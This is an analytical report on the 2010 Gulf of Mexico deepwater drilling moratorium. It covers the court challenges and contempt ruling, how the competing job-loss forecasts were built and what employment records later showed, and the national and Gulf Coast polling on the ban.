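The government's lawyers cited several cases in which judges had given agencies more latitude in an emergency. In one, a court let army engineers rely on limited computer modelling because the rainy season was starting. Feldman called the spill an "unprecedented" disaster but did not discuss these cases. The Center for Progressive Reform accused him of reviewing an emergency order as strictly as a regulation that had taken months to write.

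The article also accused Feldman of neglecting the purpose of the offshore drilling act, which makes drilling "subject to environmental safeguards" and expressly provides for suspensions, as companies know when they buy their leases. But the passage on safeguards also calls for "expeditious and orderly development", and Feldman saw no evidence that Salazar had weighed the two aims. The government answered that Salazar had done so by exempting production and shallow water.

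Lawyers disagreed about how demanding Feldman had been. In *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*, Schiff (2010), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which challenges government regulation in court, called the usual test "extremely lax" and thought the ban had failed even that. Drew (2010), in *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation*, argued that Feldman had given too little weight to the authority Congress gave the Secretary, and noted that he had not cited *Chevron*, then the leading case on judicial deference (the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024). That omission matters less than it seems, because *Chevron* concerned an agency's reading of a statute, and Feldman had ruled on whether Salazar explained his decision.

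Feldman's most serious omission was his failure to answer the government's argument that a second blowout could overwhelm the effort to deal with the first. That risk would exist even if no other rig shared the Deepwater Horizon's faults, so his comparison with aircraft does not address it. He mentioned the concern in one sentence and added a footnote calling the strain on the department's resources "a disturbing admission". The government was partly to blame, because its lawyers had presented the argument mainly as a reason to refuse an injunction. Salazar's May order had given it little or no emphasis, though he made it one of his main grounds in July.

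### Harm to the companies and to the public

Courts do not usually treat a financial loss as irreparable if money can make up for it later. The companies said they would lose crews, suppliers and long-standing customers. The government's lawyers replied by citing what Hornbeck had told investors on 4 June, three days before it sued. It had said that 21 of the 55 vessels in its main fleet were supporting deepwater drilling in the Gulf and that this work brought in roughly 35% of its revenue. Nine of the 21 were on fixed-term charters, and Hornbeck did not believe the ban entitled customers to cancel them. It expected to have enough cash for the rest of the year.

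That evidence made collapse within six months look unlikely, at least for Hornbeck. But some companies had already lost contracts, and they could not have claimed damages from the government under the Administrative Procedure Act. The government's lawyers also weakened its case by arguing that the ban affected less than 1% of the structures in the Gulf. They had compared 33 drilling rigs with about 3,600 structures, most of which had nothing to do with new deepwater wells. Feldman said this trivialised the losses, and he was persuaded that more would follow.

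The judge spent much less time on the last two tests. In the injunction itself, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order* (2010), he found that the harm to the companies outweighed any harm to the government's "legitimate interests". His opinion contains no estimate of how likely a second spill was or what it would cost. He reasoned that a rational suspension might outweigh the economic damage but an invalid one could not. Once he had decided that the ban was probably arbitrary, he had little left to weigh against the harm to the companies. Drew similarly criticized him for considering mainly the economic harm to the public and not the environmental harm.

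### The judge's investments

After the ruling, the environmental groups learned that Feldman had held shares in several oil and offshore energy companies in 2008. They asked him on 23 June to disclose his current holdings, and he agreed the next day (Feldman, 2010, *Order*). By then he had written to the federal courts' financial disclosure committee to report that he had sold his Exxon shares when the market opened on 22 June, the day after he heard the arguments and the same day he issued the injunction.

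On 2 July the groups asked him to withdraw from the case and to indicate that he would cancel the injunction. Their argument, in Defenders of Wildlife's *Defendant-Intervenors' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Relief* (2010), did not require proof of bias, because a federal judge must step aside if a reasonable observer might question his impartiality. The Supreme Court had applied that rule even to a judge who had made an honest mistake.

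Feldman stayed on the case. Exxon was not a party, but it could have benefited from an order that let deepwater drilling resume. Feldman's Exxon shares do not show that he ruled for private gain, and anyone can judge his reasoning on its merits. An appeals court could have settled the doubt by reviewing that reasoning, but none did.

### The appeals

The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi. The table lists the main rulings, from the injunction to the end of the case.

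| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2010 | Feldman | Blocks the first ban |
| 24 June 2010 | Feldman | Refuses to put the injunction on hold during the appeal |
| 8 July 2010 | Fifth Circuit, 2–1 | Also refuses |
| 16 August 2010 | Fifth Circuit | Asks Feldman whether the second ban has made the injunction irrelevant |
| 1 September 2010 | Feldman | Decides that the lawsuit can continue |
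| 29 September 2010 | Fifth Circuit, 2–1 | Dismisses the government's appeal as moot |
| 2 February 2011 | Feldman | Holds the Interior Department in contempt |
| 27 November 2012 | Fifth Circuit, 2–1 | Reverses the contempt finding |
| 9 April 2013 | Fifth Circuit | Issues a revised opinion with the same result, and the full court refuses to rehear the case, 9–5 |

The Fifth Circuit's July order, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), was two pages long. The judges refused the government's request because Salazar had made "no showing" that drilling was likely to resume during the appeal. They did not comment on whether the ban was arbitrary.

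The Center for Progressive Reform pointed out that this weakened the companies' case. They had won by showing that the ban would do them irreparable harm, but lifting it would not bring back their customers if nobody was going to drill anyway. The criticism is fair for that summer but less so for the full six months, since oil companies might have restarted work later if the injunction had held. The government also weakened its own request by announcing that a new ban was coming. The announcement discouraged companies from drilling, and the court then denied the request because nobody was about to drill.

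On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first ban and issued the second. The government argued that this made the injunction moot, meaning that a ruling on it would no longer have an effect. Feldman disagreed, because a defendant cannot normally escape a lawsuit by stopping conduct it is free to resume. The department cited 618 new documents in support of the second ban, but Feldman found that the department could have made nearly every statement in the July memorandum from material available before 28 May.

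The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 29 September in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). The majority called the injunction "legally and practically dead" and left Feldman to decide whether the ban was lawful. Judge James Dennis, who had also dissented in July, thought the court was shirking its duty. It had a record of almost 4,000 pages, he wrote, and should have decided whether the first ban was arbitrary.

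Salazar lifted the second ban two weeks later, which left little to argue about, and Hornbeck eventually agreed to drop the case. The rig company Ensco and the State of Texas had separately challenged the second ban, but Courthouse News reported that it ended before Feldman ruled on it. Lifting the ban early spared the government a ruling by Feldman, who had already called the two bans much the same. Avoiding that ruling could have been a motive, but nothing in the court papers shows that it was.

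### The contempt finding and its reversal

In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt of court for disobeying his injunction. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011) summarised the ruling as a finding that the department had broken the injunction by imposing a second ban. Feldman's reasoning was narrower, because he accepted that a new ban with new reasons was not by itself a clear breach. He had blocked the first ban because of how the department reached it.

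Feldman relied instead on how officials had behaved after the injunction. They had decided the matter again without first asking the court to send it back to the department, had repeatedly promised to restore the ban, and had told oil companies to expect a new one. *Interior Department Held In Contempt* (Russell, 2011) quotes his conclusion that each step the government took "showcases its defiance". He later ordered the government to pay about $530,000 in legal fees and costs.

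The officials had been open about their intentions. Within hours of the injunction, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. The next day he told a Senate subcommittee that he would "make sure" the moratorium stayed in place. At a meeting with industry on 28 June, someone asked whether deepwater drilling could resume, and an assistant secretary replied that the department intended to issue a second ban.

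In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2012), the Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one. Judge Leslie Southwick agreed that the department had set out to avoid the injunction's effect but held that it had not broken the injunction's terms. Feldman had prohibited officials from enforcing the May order and the accompanying notice, but he had not prohibited "a new, or even an identical, moratorium" or required them to ask his permission first. Southwick wrote that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that the offshore drilling act did not allow such a ban.

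Legal Planet's *Contempt?* (2011) had already made much the same point, complaining that Feldman expected officials to "read his mind rather than his written opinion". Feldman's wording had caused some of the confusion, because he found in the injunction that the companies would probably prove violations of the offshore drilling act, but his opinion rested on the lack of explanation for the moratorium.

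Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod dissented. She thought the majority should have considered the department's actions together instead of separately. The department had written to the operators of the 33 wells that the ban had no legal effect, but had not told the holders of the roughly 4,500 deepwater leases, who had all received notice of the ban. Salazar had twice described the moratorium as "in place". Elrod compared this with an airline union whose leaders, ordered by a court to end a mass sick-out, passed on the order so half-heartedly that the pilots could ignore it. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) replied that the department had told its staff not to enforce the ban and had later formally withdrawn it.

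In 2012 Judge Southwick also wrote that the national importance of the case weakened the contempt finding. Judge Elrod found this troubling, and Southwick dropped it from the revised opinion of 2013. Four judges still objected when the full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. Judge Edith Brown Clement warned that a party could now act purely to evade an order as long as it obeyed the order's exact words.

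The majority had the better legal argument, because contempt requires a clear breach of a clear order. But Elrod's account of those weeks was more realistic. Although the department obeyed the injunction, its public statements still had much of the ban's effect.

### What the injunction changed

The injunction does not seem to have restarted any deepwater drilling. Elrod wrote that "no one resumed drilling", and the majority did not dispute it. An executive from the shallow-water driller Hercules Offshore attended the 28 June meeting and took the assistant secretary's answer as a signal that companies should not spend money restarting wells that a new ban would soon stop. The appeals court's remark in July was therefore accurate, but it does not show that companies had no wish to drill.

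Drew argued that the early court victory may also have helped the industry in a less visible way, by persuading oil companies not to abandon the Gulf. Her evidence was that only two of the 33 rigs had left by late August. But the second ban had been in force for six weeks by then, and according to the newspaper report she cited, companies were waiting to see how long it would last. The injunction may have encouraged them to wait, but the prospect of the ban ending in November would have too.

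Feldman's ruling had a clearer effect on the government's paperwork. He had objected to a missing explanation, which Salazar could supply without letting any rigs return to work. Salazar's July memorandum provided most of it. The memorandum also set conditions for lifting the ban early, which the May order had lacked, and Salazar used them in October to justify ending the ban.

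## Forecast and measured job losses

Judge Feldman blocked the first ban partly because he believed it would do lasting economic harm. That summer, forecasts by economists, trade groups and the government ranged from about 8,000 lost jobs to nearly a million. Employment records later showed no sign of the larger losses, even in the Louisiana parishes (the state's counties) that depend most on offshore drilling. But BP was spending billions of dollars on the clean-up along the same coast, so the records cannot isolate the ban's own effect on jobs.

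### The forecasts of 2010

The Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association, a trade group, soon warned that the first ban could eliminate more than 30,000 jobs. In July, Mason, a banking professor at Louisiana State University, forecast a much smaller loss of 8,169 jobs in the Gulf states and 12,046 nationwide in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration* (2010). His sponsor was a project of an energy lobby group, according to the American Energy Alliance's *LSU Professor To Testify Before US Senate Regarding Detrimental Energy, Tax Policies* (2010).

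The Interior Department's internal estimate was nearly three times as high as Mason's. On 10 July, two days before the second ban, the department expected a six-month halt to eliminate 9,000 direct jobs and 13,797 indirect ones. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana read out those figures at a September hearing (Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship 2014). Mason's forecast, which a lobby group sponsored, was therefore the lowest of the main ones, and the department that imposed the ban produced one of the higher ones. Differences in method explain the gaps between the forecasts at least as much as motive does.

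On 16 September the government published a new estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 job losses in the Department of Commerce report, which several agencies wrote. Mason replied within a week with a figure of 19,536, according to Van Ryan's (2010) American Petroleum Institute post, *New Study*.

| Date in 2010 | Forecaster | Method | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association (trade group) | Apparently a fixed number of jobs per halted rig | 30,000 to 46,000 |
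| 10 July | Interior Department (internal) | Rig jobs plus a multiplier | About 23,000 |
| July | Mason, sponsored by the American Energy Alliance's project | Value of lost oil times a multiplier | 8,169 |
| 16 September | Several federal agencies | Lost drilling spending and a reduced multiplier | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| 21 September | Mason (sponsor unclear) | Lost drilling spending and a full multiplier | 19,536 |

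Mason quotes the top industry forecast as 46,200 lost jobs and mentions 1,400 workers in the same sentence. The first number is exactly 33 times the second, so the forecasters probably assumed that each of the 33 halted rigs supported 1,400 jobs and that all of those jobs would be lost. An average deepwater rig had about 210 workers, so they would have counted five or six jobs elsewhere for every job on a rig.

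Some predictions were more extreme. In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Aldy (2014) cites the head of a Florida investment firm who expected a long ban to destroy up to 200,000 drilling and service jobs, and who applied a multiplier of 4.7 to predict total job losses of nearly a million. The whole oil and gas industry in the Gulf states, including support services, employed about 110,000 people.

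Other large figures counted existing jobs rather than predicting losses. The business information company Dun & Bradstreet counted 16,580 firms in industries that the ban could affect, and the small ones among them had 153,502 employees, according to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *The Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2013). Facing South's *The great Gulf offshore drilling jobs hoax* (2010) reported that Louisiana's brief against the ban mentioned 150,000 jobs related to offshore work. Most of these workers were at businesses that would at worst lose some sales.

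### How a multiplier model works

When a rig stops drilling, its operator buys less pipe, drilling fluid and food. The boats that carry those supplies make fewer trips, so their owners buy less fuel and may lay off crew. The owners and crew then spend less in local shops and restaurants. A multiplier is a number that converts the first loss into the total loss, based on how much each industry normally buys from the others.

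Mason calculated his July forecast with a Commerce Department model that gives each state a multiplier for each industry. In the model, every $1 million of lost oil and gas output eliminates about 6.9 jobs in Louisiana and about 8.3 in Texas.

1. He took the trade association's estimate that the ban would keep the equivalent of 80,000 barrels of oil a day off the market, or about 14.6 million barrels in six months.
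2. At $79 a barrel, that oil was worth $1.16 billion.
3. He divided the loss among four Gulf states by their shares of offshore reserves. Louisiana's share was $688 million.
4. He multiplied each share by the state's jobs figure. For Louisiana, $688 million times 6.9 jobs per million gives about 4,700 jobs.

He also used the model to divide the losses by occupation, and he expected the Gulf states to lose 974 jobs in health care and social assistance and 260 in education.

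The first step of Mason's estimate was wrong because it counted oil as lost during the six months of the ban when most of it would have arrived later. Wells that were already producing kept producing, so the ban removed very little oil from the market in 2010. The Department of Commerce report put the shortfall at 3.1 million barrels that year and 30 million in 2011, all of it delayed rather than lost. Mason also left out the fall in spending on drilling, which began during the ban, and he admitted that omitting lost investment made his estimate too low. The first error raised his total and the second lowered it. His total was near the bottom of the government's later range, but this is a coincidence and does not confirm either figure.

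The Interior Department's estimate depended on a different assumption, that nearly everyone who worked on a deepwater rig would lose their job. It counted 9,000 of these direct losses and added about 1.5 other lost jobs for each one. If only 2,000 rig workers lost their jobs, as the government later estimated, the same ratio gives a total of about 5,000. The total therefore depended on the number of direct losses, and in June and July nobody knew how many crews the companies would dismiss.

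Multiplier models also assume that a change is permanent and that nothing else happens at the same time. Neither was true in the Gulf that summer, because the companies knew the planned end date of the ban and BP was hiring boats and workers all along the coast.

### Reworking the government's estimate

The government was slow to study the economic cost. Rebecca Blank, a senior economic official at the Commerce Department, told senators in September that she knew of no economic analysis done before the first ban. In late July Christina Romer, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had told Landrieu that the administration did not yet have data on the impact, although the Interior Department had produced an internal estimate more than two weeks earlier.

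For the September report, government economists interviewed companies familiar with more than half of the large floating rigs in the Gulf. Drilling contractors said they were keeping most of their crews because skilled workers would be expensive to replace, and were assigning them to maintenance and upgrades. The economists promised the companies confidentiality, so outsiders could not check the answers. But the economists published their other inputs, and the estimate is easy to rebuild.

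| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rig workers before the ban | 46 rigs × 210 workers | 9,660 |
| Rigs not drilling, on average | 46 rigs − 15 still working | 31, of which 4 had left the Gulf |
| Rig jobs lost | 17.5% on the 27 idle rigs, all on the 4 that left | About 2,000 |
| Spending lost in six months | 47.5% on the 27 idle rigs, all on the 4 that left | $1.95 billion |
| After subtracting wages still paid | $1.95 billion − $141 million | $1.81 billion |
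| Jobs lost, full multiplier | $1.81 billion ÷ $92,136 per job | About 19,700 |
| Jobs lost, reduced multiplier | 40% to 60% of 19,700 | About 7,900 to 11,800 |

The companies kept about four in five of their rig workers. Nearly half of the 2,000 lost jobs were on the four rigs that left. The economists counted those jobs as lost, though many of the workers probably went abroad with their rigs.

The spending figures rely on an industry rule of thumb that about half the cost of drilling a well goes to renting the rig and its core crew, and the other half to supplies and specialist services. Oil companies usually rent deepwater rigs on long contracts, so the economists assumed that the companies kept paying rent and cut almost all other spending. The affected rigs had cost an average of $643,595 a day to run. Under these assumptions, the companies paid about $1.6 billion over six months to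 rent rigs that were not drilling. The job estimates exclude that cost, but it helps explain why so many crews stayed employed.

Workers would still receive the $141 million. Most of it was pay for specialists whose employers had kept them on, and the economists expected laid-off rig workers to get $40 million of it from a fund BP had set up.

The divisor of $92,136 came from the government's analysis of its 2009 economic stimulus, in which officials estimated how much spending creates one job for a year. The job-loss estimate is therefore in job-years, as a footnote in the report explains. Two people who each lose six months' work lose one job-year between them, so 8,000 to 12,000 job-years could mean 16,000 to 24,000 people out of work for the length of the ban. Landrieu and other senators discussed the figure as if it were a number of people.

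### Did the government assume the good news?

Each step of the estimate up to the 19,700 jobs relied on interviews or fairly standard figures. The economists then cut that number by 40% to 60%. They gave sensible reasons for some reduction, but wrote that they did not know "with precision" how large it should be, and they did not derive the range from any data.

Michael Giberson, writing on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, concluded that the government had reached its lower figure mainly by assumption. Before the cut, the result was close to the 23,000 lost jobs that Interior officials had expected in July, so the cut accounted for most of the improvement. Mason's September figure of 19,536 jobs supports the same conclusion, since dividing the government's rounded $1.8 billion by $92,136 gives that number. Mason had also complained that there was no good reason to subtract the $141 million,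 but his jobs figure seems to include that subtraction.

In *Gulf Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kreutzer (2010) argued that consistent logic would give an estimate of 20,000 to 40,000 lost jobs. Removing the cut gives roughly the lower number, and then converting job-years into six-month jobs would give the higher one.

One of the economists' two reasons for the cut was that firms hesitate to dismiss people during a short interruption. The rig contractors had said this themselves, and it was reasonable to expect some suppliers to do the same. But small suppliers have less cash to pay idle staff, and Blank confirmed at the hearing that nobody had interviewed small business owners for the report.

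The other reason was that BP had spent more than $8 billion on the spill in the first three months of the ban, while spending on deepwater drilling had fallen by only about $1 billion. BP's spending matters for total employment on the coast but much less for the effect of the ban, because BP would have had to clean up its oil whether or not other companies were drilling. The clean-up reduced the economic harm from the ban only where it employed boats and people that the ban had idled.

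The government's estimate was probably too high in one respect. Like everyone else, its economists assumed that all 46 rigs would have kept working as before if there had been no ban. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic, because after such an accident companies would have stopped to review their safety procedures and regulators would have examined permits more closely. They did not estimate the effect of this slowdown, so the size of the overestimate is unknown. Kreutzer objected that the report ignored delays to shallow-water drilling, an omission that would make the estimate too low. Blank agreed that her staff had studied only deepwater rigs.

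I put more weight on the 2,000 lost rig jobs than on the total. Companies had told the economists about the rigs directly, but the economists estimated the onshore losses using a multiplier and a guess.

Salazar's department had an estimate of 23,000 lost jobs when he issued the second ban, and he lifted that ban four weeks after the government published a much lower estimate. This timing counts against the idea that job forecasts forced him to lift it.

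### What the records showed

By mid-September, 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment insurance for reasons they linked to the ban, out of more than 300,000 claimants in those states. The count leaves out the self-employed, who could not claim. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes that do most to support offshore drilling rose by 0.7% between April and July, the same as in the whole state.

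Mason nevertheless restated his forecast as fact in December, saying in PR Newswire's *Obama Drilling Reversal Jeopardizes Trillions in Economic Opportunity* (2010) that the ban had "cost nearly 20,000 Gulf workers their jobs as of September".

Aldy, who had moved to Harvard by then, made the most careful attempt to measure the moratorium's effect on jobs. He was not a disinterested observer, because he was the White House official who had rearranged the summary of the 30-day report in May 2010. But he used public data and published the checks that weaken his main result.

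He used monthly job counts for 534 counties and parishes in the five Gulf states, which the government compiles from employers' unemployment insurance records and which leave out the self-employed. Of the 139 coastal counties and parishes, he treated the five oil parishes (Iberia, Lafayette, Lafourche, St Mary and Terrebonne) as affected by the ban from June to October, and the other 134 as affected by the spill from May to July. He used the remaining 395, all inland, as the comparison group.

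The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one place with the change in another over the same months. In simplified form, his model was:

ln(jobs) = county level + month effect + β × (other coastal county during the spill) + γ × (oil parish during the ban) + error

The county level accounts for lasting differences in the number of jobs between counties, and the month effect for changes that all the counties share. The remaining term, γ, is the percentage by which employment in the oil parishes departed from the inland pattern. The comparison works only if the oil parishes would otherwise have followed that pattern.

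Aldy found that employment in the oil parishes was 1.2% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 2.0%), a difference of about 3,000 jobs. Average wages there were about 2% higher. Employment in these parishes had stayed roughly flat, and the gain is relative to places where it fell over the summer.

The clearest loss was on Florida's Gulf coast south of the Panhandle, where employment was 2.7%, or about 50,000 jobs, lower than expected. The ban cannot have caused this directly, because nobody was drilling off Florida. Tourists stayed away, and that stretch of coast received very little clean-up work.

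### How firm the Louisiana result is

The estimated gain in the oil parishes depends on the years and the comparison group used. Many places lose jobs every summer and regain them in the autumn, and a single year of data is not enough to separate that cycle from the effects of the spill and the ban. Aldy therefore repeated the analysis with data from 2008 to 2010, and also changed the comparison group.

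| Comparison | Oil parishes, 2010 data | Oil parishes, 2008–2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Inland Gulf counties | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| The same, with separate seasonal patterns for the coast | +2.2% | +0.3% |
| The same, with separate seasonal patterns for each state | +1.0% | −0.5% |
| Counties in the rest of the United States | −0.5% | −1.0% |
| Inland Gulf counties, leaving out Texas | +2.2% | +1.0% |
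| Inland Gulf counties, with a narrower definition of the coast | +1.0% | −0.3% |

The estimates in the right-hand column, and the −0.5% on the left, could each be due to chance. The safest reading is that total employment in the oil parishes barely changed. But the margin of error on the −0.2% runs from about −1.7% to +1.2%, so the five parishes could have lost more than 4,000 jobs.

The wage result was more consistent, with a rise of 2% to 3% in nearly every version of the analysis. Sales tax revenue in the oil parishes also rose by 11% relative to inland parishes in the year from July 2010. These figures are hard to reconcile with a regional collapse. Aldy calculated that every published forecast of job losses lay outside the range of his estimates for coastal Louisiana as a whole.

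The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because they predicted the effect of the ban, while Aldy measured the combined effect of the ban, the spill and the clean-up.

### Why this does not show that the ban was costless

BP had spent nearly $10 billion on the clean-up by mid-September. The response involved nearly 50,000 people and 8,000 vessels at its height, and BP paid boat owners $1,200 to $3,000 a day. BP had also paid nearly $400 million in damage claims by late August, and the independent body that took over the claims paid almost $300 million more in its first month, over a third of it in Louisiana. If the ban eliminated several thousand jobs in the oil parishes while the clean-up created as many, Aldy's method would show no change.

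One way to isolate the ban's effect is to compare the oil parishes with the rest of coastal Louisiana, which had the spill and the clean-up but little exposure to the ban. With the 2010 data, employment in the oil parishes did about one percentage point better. With the longer data, it did about 1.4 points worse, which would be roughly 4,000 jobs. Aldy called this comparison inconclusive. He thought the ban had probably had little economic impact and that clean-up work had been concentrated in the oil parishes. If he was right about the clean-up, that work could also have hidden a larger loss from the ban.

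Evidence of job losses in the industry closest to the rigs is mixed. Employment in mining support, which includes contract drilling, was 6.3% lower than expected in the oil parishes with the 2010 data, but the effect disappeared with the longer data. In coastal Alabama it was 11% lower with either set of data. In the Louisiana coastal parishes outside the oil group it was 14% higher with the longer data. Some of these differences may be noise, because the government withholds figures that could identify individual firms, and Aldy had usable data for only 118 counties.

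In later testimony to Congress, Mason (2015) cited a different measure, a $1.6 billion fall in Louisiana's real output from oil and gas extraction in 2010, though he conceded that the effect of the ban was difficult to isolate. Most of that fall must have had other causes, because the 3.1 million barrels that the ban delayed in 2010 were worth only about $245 million at the price he had used in his July forecast.

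The losses might have grown if the ban had lasted longer. Companies told the government's economists that they were waiting to see what happened but could not keep idle crews indefinitely. Aldy suggested that the possibility of an early end encouraged them to wait. We can therefore infer little about the effects of a ban of two or three years from the mild effect on employment of a short ban with a known end date.

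### Who bore the losses

In June 2010 BP agreed with the White House to set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the ban. A charity, the Baton Rouge Area Foundation, ran the fund and offered grants of $3,000 to $30,000. In the first round that September, it paid $5.6 million to 347 people, fewer than the combined crews of two large rigs. It opened a second round in spring 2011 for people whose jobs had supported the rigs, such as caterers and shipyard workers, and paid about $5.8 million to 408 of them.

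The two rounds used a little over a tenth of the money. Government economists had expected laid-off rig workers alone to receive $40 million, enough for about 1,300 people at the maximum grant. Aldy saw the low take-up as further evidence that few people had lost their jobs. That is plausible for rig crews, since contractors had said they were keeping them. The evidence is weaker for suppliers, because the second round came months after the ban and people who had lost overtime or customers, but not a job, did not qualify.

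Small businesses on shore were probably the most exposed. Landrieu gave the example of Charley G's, a restaurant in Lafayette with 44 employees. Its owner had frozen hiring and pay, and expected to stop serving lunch and cut 11 jobs if business got worse. Counts of laid-off rig workers don't include losses like these, and some would not appear in employment data at all.

In March 2016 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who oversaw most of the spill litigation, ruled that BP was not liable under the Oil Pollution Act for businesses' losses from the moratorium. The act makes a polluter pay for economic losses that result from damage by its oil, but these businesses had lost money because the government stopped other companies from drilling. They could not claim damages from the government under the Administrative Procedure Act either, so many suppliers had to absorb their losses.

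## Polls, protests and pressure from Gulf politicians

Most Americans supported the drilling ban while oil was still leaking into the Gulf, but by August the country was evenly split. Gulf Coast residents were divided in June and mostly opposed by July, and Louisiana politicians of both parties campaigned against the ban. Salazar lifted it three weeks before the November 2010 midterms, so critics suspected that he had given in to pressure or wanted to help his party.

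### What the country thought

At least five national polls that summer asked about the ban itself.

| Dates in 2010 | Pollster | Sample | Question, in short | For the ban | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | CNN/Opinion Research | 534 adults | Approve or disapprove of suspending all new offshore drilling for six months? | 58% | 41% |
| 16–20 June | CBS News/New York Times | 1,259 adults | A good idea because drilling needs new safety rules, or a bad idea because of lost income and jobs? | About 67% | 30% |
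| 17–24 June | Marist College | 813 registered voters | Support or oppose a temporary halt to new drilling in "currently protected areas"? | 46% | 45% |
| 7–11 July | ABC News/Washington Post | 1,288 adults | Support or oppose the six-month ban while authorities investigate the spill? | 56% | 39% |
| 14–15 August | Gallup | About half of 1,074 adults | Keep the ban, or lift it and let drilling resume before November? | 46% | 47% |

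Grist's *Public support for offshore drilling continues to plummet* (2010) used the CNN result to rebut Haley Barbour, the Republican governor of Mississippi, who had called the ban worse than the spill. In *Poll*, Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues reported an even larger majority in the CBS News and New York Times poll. Marist's figure was probably lower because of its wording, since the ban mostly stopped work in areas already open to drilling.

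Gallup's *Americans Divided About Future Gulf Drilling* reported in August that the public was evenly split over whether to lift the ban, and Planetsave gave the exact figures. Two-thirds of Republicans wanted to lift it, and nearly as many Democrats wanted to keep it. BP had capped the well a month earlier, so support for the ban may well have fallen. But the size of any fall is uncertain because Gallup was the only pollster to offer an early end as an option.

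The poll that opponents of the ban quoted most asked about banning offshore drilling altogether. Bloomberg News reported in July that 73% of Americans opposed Obama's ban on deepwater drilling. But Boehlert (2010) pointed out in *Bloomberg News misrepresents its own Obama/BP polling results* that the pollsters had offered people two statements. People could agree either that the spill proved offshore drilling was too dangerous and "should be banned in U.S. waters", or that it was a "freak accident" and drilling could be safe. Those who wanted a six-month pause for a safety review had no suitable answer. Mother Jones' *Bloomberg's Bad Oil Drilling Poll* (2010) contrasted the 73% with the 39% who opposed the ban in an ABC News and Washington Post poll conducted the same week. The magazine conceded that the ABC question was also imperfect because it did not mention that the ban covered only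 deep water.

The two results are compatible. ABC and the Post also asked what should happen after the six months, and 44% wanted about as much offshore drilling as before, 21% wanted more and 31% wanted less. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have supported the ban and wanted drilling to return to its old level or higher afterward. Many Americans seem to have wanted a pause, as Salazar had announced.

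### What the Gulf Coast thought

The CBS News and New York Times pollsters interviewed 318 people in the coastal counties of Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, with a margin of error of six points. These residents were divided on the ban, according to *US Poll Finds Deep Concern About Energy and Economy* (Broder and Connelly, 2010). Dutton and colleagues found that they were about as angry about the spill as other Americans, and that four in ten reported at least some financial hardship from it. But 54% of the coastal residents wanted more offshore drilling, compared with 42% of the whole country.

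The July ABC News/Washington Post poll found that 60% of Gulf Coast residents opposed the ban, according to *The Louisiana Paradox* (Yeoman, 2010). The poll's archive record gives the number of extra Gulf interviews as 241 in one place and 214 in another (ABC News/Washington Post, 2012). Either number implies a margin of error of about seven points, so chance cannot explain the 21-point gap between the coast and the country. Gulf opinion may also have hardened between June and July, but this is less certain because the two polls asked different questions.

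Gulf residents opposed the ban even though they took the spill more seriously than other Americans did. In the July poll, 79% of them called it a major disaster, compared with 68% nationally, and they were more likely to want criminal charges against BP.

Yeoman interviewed a family who held both views. Forest Foytlin, who worked on a deepwater rig, had thought a 30-day halt to new permits was reasonable but six months was arbitrary. He had been taking home $3,000 every two weeks until his employer moved him to a workshop at $10 an hour, and the family went on food stamps. His wife, Cherri, campaigned both for people the spill had harmed and against the ban, which she called a "punch in the stomach". She said she would gladly see her husband leave the oil industry if the government offered retraining and there were clean-energy jobs nearby.

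Polls of Louisiana voters showed strong support for drilling in general. In mid-June, Public Policy Polling asked 492 of them about drilling off the state's shore, and 77% supported it while 12% opposed it, according to Jensen's *Louisianans Support Off-Shore Drilling*. The firm's president concluded that Louisianans seemed more worried about closed rigs than closed beaches, but 45% were more concerned about drilling's economic impact and 41% about its environmental impact, a difference within the margin of error.

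Support for drilling rose to 82% in an August poll of 403 people, according to Jensen's *Oil Drilling Support Nearly Unanimous in Louisiana*. But the firm had switched to polling likely voters, a more conservative group, so the increase may reflect who answered. Neither poll measures opposition to the ban, since a voter could favour drilling and still accept a pause.

### Why the coast differed, and whether opinion stayed changed

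Two academic studies suggest that the local economy mattered more than exposure to the oil. Bishop (2013), in *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion*, used a panel survey conducted in 12 rounds between 2008 and 2010. Support for offshore drilling fell considerably after the spill. Living in a county that depended heavily on the offshore industry did not predict a person's view of drilling before the spill, but it did afterwards, when people in those counties became a distinct pro-drilling group. Living in a county affected by the spill made no significant difference.

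Bishop's explanation is that most people rarely think about drilling policy until a disaster makes them, and only then consider what new restrictions would cost their own community. That is plausible, but the first ban came only five weeks after the explosion, so some of the effect may have come from the ban itself, which directly threatened those communities' income.

For *In the Wake of the Spill*, Hamilton, Safford and Ulrich (2012) surveyed about 2,000 people by telephone in coastal Louisiana and Florida, mostly between July and September 2010, and asked about the deepwater ban itself. Louisianans reported more harm from the spill than Floridians but were less likely to support a moratorium. The difference in support remained after the researchers accounted for spill effects and personal characteristics. They attributed it to physical differences between the two coastlines, which had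 shaped different economies. Florida's beaches draw tourists, and nobody was drilling off them, so a drilling ban did little harm to the state's economy.

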